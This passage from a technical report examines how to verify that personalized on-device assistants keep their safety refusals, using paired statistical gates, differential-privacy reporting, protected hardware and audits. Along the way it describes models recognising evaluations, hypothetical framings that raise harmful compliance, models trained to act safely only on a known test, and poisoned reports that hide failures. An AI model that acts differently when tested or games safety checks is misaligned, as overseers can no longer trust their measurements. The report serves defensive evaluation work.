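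The result applies only to requests like those in the test. Gemma 4 answered far more of Karne's indirect requests than blunt ones, so a phone that tested only blunt requests would give it a nearly perfect score.

Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models did this better than chance, though even the best scored only 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same study, presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, and some framings raised compliance with HarmBench requests by as much as 30 points. Test requests should therefore look like messages the owner might send.

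Few models would get a perfect safety score. Before any fine-tuning, the larger Llama in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of harmful requests. A gate should therefore compare the personalized model with the shipped one on the same requests, one by one. Suppose the shipped model fails on 25 of 500 requests and the personalized model fails on 35. If 12 requests changed from a refusal to a harmful answer and 2 changed the other way, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If the two models had answered different sets of requests, the same 10-request gap could easily be due to chance.

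The phone should also compare each new adapter with the shipped model, not just with the previous adapter. Otherwise, losses too small to fail the test could add up over several months.

Passing the gate also means less when a phone can keep trying. If a gate wrongly accepts a bad adapter 10% of the time, a phone that retrains until one passes has a 65% chance of accepting a bad one within ten attempts. Limiting retries would help. *Safe Personal RSI* allows at most two repairs per attempt and keeps the current version if none passes.

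### Reporting failures without revealing which devices failed

A phone can reject a bad adapter without reporting it, but the developer needs to know how often this happens. If one in ten phones rejects its adapter, the training program needs fixing. But reporting a failed test could hint at something private, such as that the owner often writes about drugs.

The developer could collect the results with differential privacy, the limit on any one person's influence that Google uses when it trains Gboard's models. To define it exactly, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the program that produces the published result. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every possible set of results S,

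P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0, one person's data has no effect on the result. Technology companies and the US Census Bureau use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In 2025, NIST published guidelines to help organizations evaluate vendors' differential privacy claims.

One simple method is randomized response, which survey researchers developed in the mid-twentieth century to ask embarrassing questions. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* explains that respondents flip coins to decide how to answer, so no single answer is certain to be true.

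Suppose 100,000 phones report whether their models passed the refusal test. Each phone reports truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. If p is the true failure rate, the expected share of failure reports is

0.75 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If 30% of the phones report failure, the developer can estimate that

p = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%

with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The developer learns the rate but not which phones failed. A phone that reports a failure has only a 25% chance of having actually failed. Here ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, because a failed phone is three times as likely as a passing one to report failure.

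This method makes rare failures hard to detect. If one phone in 10,000 fails, the 10 failed phones among 100,000 add an average of only 5 failure reports to the 25,000 expected from noise, while chance can easily move the total by 270 in either direction. The developer would need about 290 million phones to reduce the margin of error to the failure rate.

Privacy also weakens when a phone reports repeatedly. If each phone reported monthly with fresh randomness and its actual result stayed the same, a phone that failed would send about nine failure reports a year, and a phone that passed would send about three. The developer could often tell them apart.

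When Google used randomized reports to find new Gboard words, it limited each phone to an average of one word a day for 60 days, with ε = 10 per word, according to Sun and Sun. That setting alone gives weak protection, because in a simple pass-or-fail report it would produce a false answer only about once in 22,000 reports. Combining reports from 500,000 users at each stage and dropping rare results gave a stronger guarantee of ε = 0.315 per word.

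Apple uses randomized reports to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji feature. If users opt in, Apple asks their devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and some devices send a random answer. Hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. Asking whether an adapter passed a test would be simpler.

Apple also uses this technique to improve its artificial test data. It sends numerical summaries of artificial emails to devices, and each device reports, with noise, which ones are closest to its owner's recent emails. Apple can then generate more emails like the ones devices pick most often. Before release, a developer could train copies of its assistant on such emails and measure the loss of refusals. These tests would be more realistic than tests on Alpaca, but they would still leave out unusual archives.

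The count is much more accurate if a program collects the true reports and adds noise only once, to the total. With ε = 1 and standard noise, a count of 10 failures would be off by no more than about 3 in 95% of cases. With the randomized reports above, the margin would be about 540 phones. But users would have to trust the program with their true reports.

### Google's "provably private insights"

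Google runs that program in protected hardware. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes and summarizes recordings. It builds on the system that finds new Gboard words, adding a language model to read the private text. Phones whose owners have turned on "Improve for everyone" upload some encrypted transcripts. Inside the protected hardware, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights sorts each transcript by topic, such as reminders or business meetings. Another program then counts the transcripts in each topic and releases only the totals, with noise added.

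Developers can change the question they ask the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects the totals whatever the question is.

Lagzdin and Ramage give a guarantee of ε = 1 per user for their example. But the system's white paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system protects each upload, so a developer who wants to protect each user for, say, a week has to schedule the phone's uploads carefully. Even then, the system doesn't prevent leaks through side channels or stop people from submitting fake data.

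By June 2026, the system was still fairly small. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Google's production jobs ran only on CPUs, used the same 4-billion-weight model and processed up to about 100,000 inputs per batch.

Such a system could probably count lost refusals, although this is an inference and Google has not described this use. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a language model in the protected hardware could rate the output of an on-device model, for example by checking the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. The same model could instead check whether a personalized assistant gave harmful help.

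The main design question is what the phones should upload. Real conversations are sensitive, and they are an inefficient way to measure safety because few ordinary users ask for harmful help. If 10 of 100,000 conversations contained a harmful request and the assistant complied with three, the noise could hide the problem.

Uploading answers to test requests would be better. Each of 100,000 phones could give its personalized model one request, chosen at random from a set of 500, and upload the answer. If about 10% of the answers were harmful, the developer would know the average failure rate to within about 0.2 points, before accounting for any noise or errors in judging. But it couldn't tell whether every model failed a tenth of the requests or a tenth of the models failed all of them, and those problems need different fixes. The developer could tell the difference if each phone uploaded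 answers to all 500 requests, but then 100,000 answers would cover only 200 phones.

### Errors in the test itself

Automated judges may be least reliable for the models that most need testing. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) rechecked about 80 replies from each of 12 models. Agreement with the automated judge fell sharply as the models' attack success rates rose (correlation −0.96), partly because the most vulnerable models were small and often gave unclear replies. The judge's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. The study recommends that people check at least 10% of the replies in any safety test of a small model. On a private device, this would require the owner's permission.

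Even the better judges make many mistakes. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 84.9 for its own 8-billion-weight judge, while Llama Guard 3 scored 68.8 on requests and 65.1 on answers. Suppose a phone's judge wrongly flags 2% of safe refusals. A model that refused all 500 harmful requests would still get about 10 flags, so a gate that allowed no flags would reject almost every adapter. If the judge caught only 60% of harmful answers, zero flags would rule out failure rates above about 1%, instead of the 0.6% possible with a judge that caught them all. Comparing a personalized model with the shipped one cancels some of these errors, but not those caused by a change in writing style or by incoherent answers, which misled the judge in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues.

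Test requests can also leak into training. If a phone mixes safety examples into the owner's data and then tests the model on the same examples, it may pass because it has memorized them. The assistant might also save the test in its chat history and learn from it in the next training session. The developer can avoid both problems by keeping test requests out of the safety examples and the chat history, and by sending new ones after each training session.

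These precautions should be enough for a well-meaning user. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that someone who knows the test could train a model to behave safely only on that test. An owner with full control of the device can read every request that runs on it, including those from the test.

### Missing and false reports

Apple and Google collect these statistics only from people who opt in, and those people may differ from everyone else. If 20% of users take part and 5% of their models fail, the failure rate across all users could be anywhere from 1% to 81%. The extremes are unlikely, but the bias could still be serious. For example, the pharmacist who writes about overdoses may be unusually likely both to have a model that has lost its refusals and to decline to share data.

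False reports are a particular problem for randomized response because the calculation that removes the noise also magnifies the effect of dishonest devices, as Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) show in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of the 100,000 phones in the example and makes them all report failure. The estimate rises from 10% to 11.4%. If those phones only lied about their test results and then randomized their reports as intended, it would rise to 10.9%.

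An attacker could also hide a problem. If 10% of honest phones failed, the attacker could bring the estimated failure rate down to zero by making about 17% of all phones always report a pass. With ordinary reports, false passes could lower the estimate but not bring it to zero, because the honest failures would still be counted.

More detailed reports can be easier to manipulate. Cheu, Smith and Ullman found that, for some kinds of statistics, the distortion an attacker can cause grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible answers. Asking phones which of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics they failed on could therefore give an attacker more influence than asking only whether they failed. As defenses, Cheu and colleagues suggest having devices prove that they ran the correct reporting software, or using cryptography to combine reports before adding noise.

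The developer can also look for suspicious patterns. In one test in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2019), this removed almost all of the fake users' influence, but with another reporting method, the attack still worked despite two countermeasures.

False reports are most likely to come from a participant who has poisoned a shared model and wants to hide the damage. A well-meaning user has little reason to send them, and an owner who has removed the safeguards can stop reporting altogether. The developer holds the shared model, so it can test that model directly instead of relying on participants' reports.

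### Private audits of individual models

Outside researchers can already audit a shipped on-device model without special access. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used only a public programming interface and ordinary hardware to test one such model for overconfidence, invented facts and needless refusals. Volunteers could test their personalized assistants in the same way if the platform owner let their apps send requests to them. Developers would still have to trust the volunteers to report accurate scores.

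A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need for that trust. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), by Commey, Appiah and colleagues, each client tests a shared model on its own data and proves that the model's average error is below a set limit, without revealing the exact figure. The server counts the valid proofs. Each proof took at most about half a second to produce, but the models only recognized handwritten digits or physical activities. The prototype also proves only that a number is below the limit, not that the client calculated it correctly, so a client could pass with a made-up number.

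Protected hardware can already run a full safety test on a language model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model's provider sends encrypted weights to a protected server and an auditor sends an encrypted test. The server runs the test without showing either side the other's files, then publishes a signed score with hashes of the model and the test. People who later use the model through protected hardware can check that it is the one that was tested.

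Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on a protected server, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the toxic conversation benchmark, it gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The protected server generated only 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU.

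This design could also work for personal adapters. A phone would encrypt its adapter and upload it to a protected server that already had the shipped model. The developer would receive a score without seeing the adapter, and the owner would not see the test requests. Leaked tests and invented scores would therefore be much less of a problem. However, as with training on a protected server, private information would leave the phone.

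Cost is the other obstacle. At the prototype's speed and price, generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours and cost $2.90 per adapter. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary GPU use. That would lower the price to about 30 cents per adapter, or $300,000 to test a million users' adapters once.
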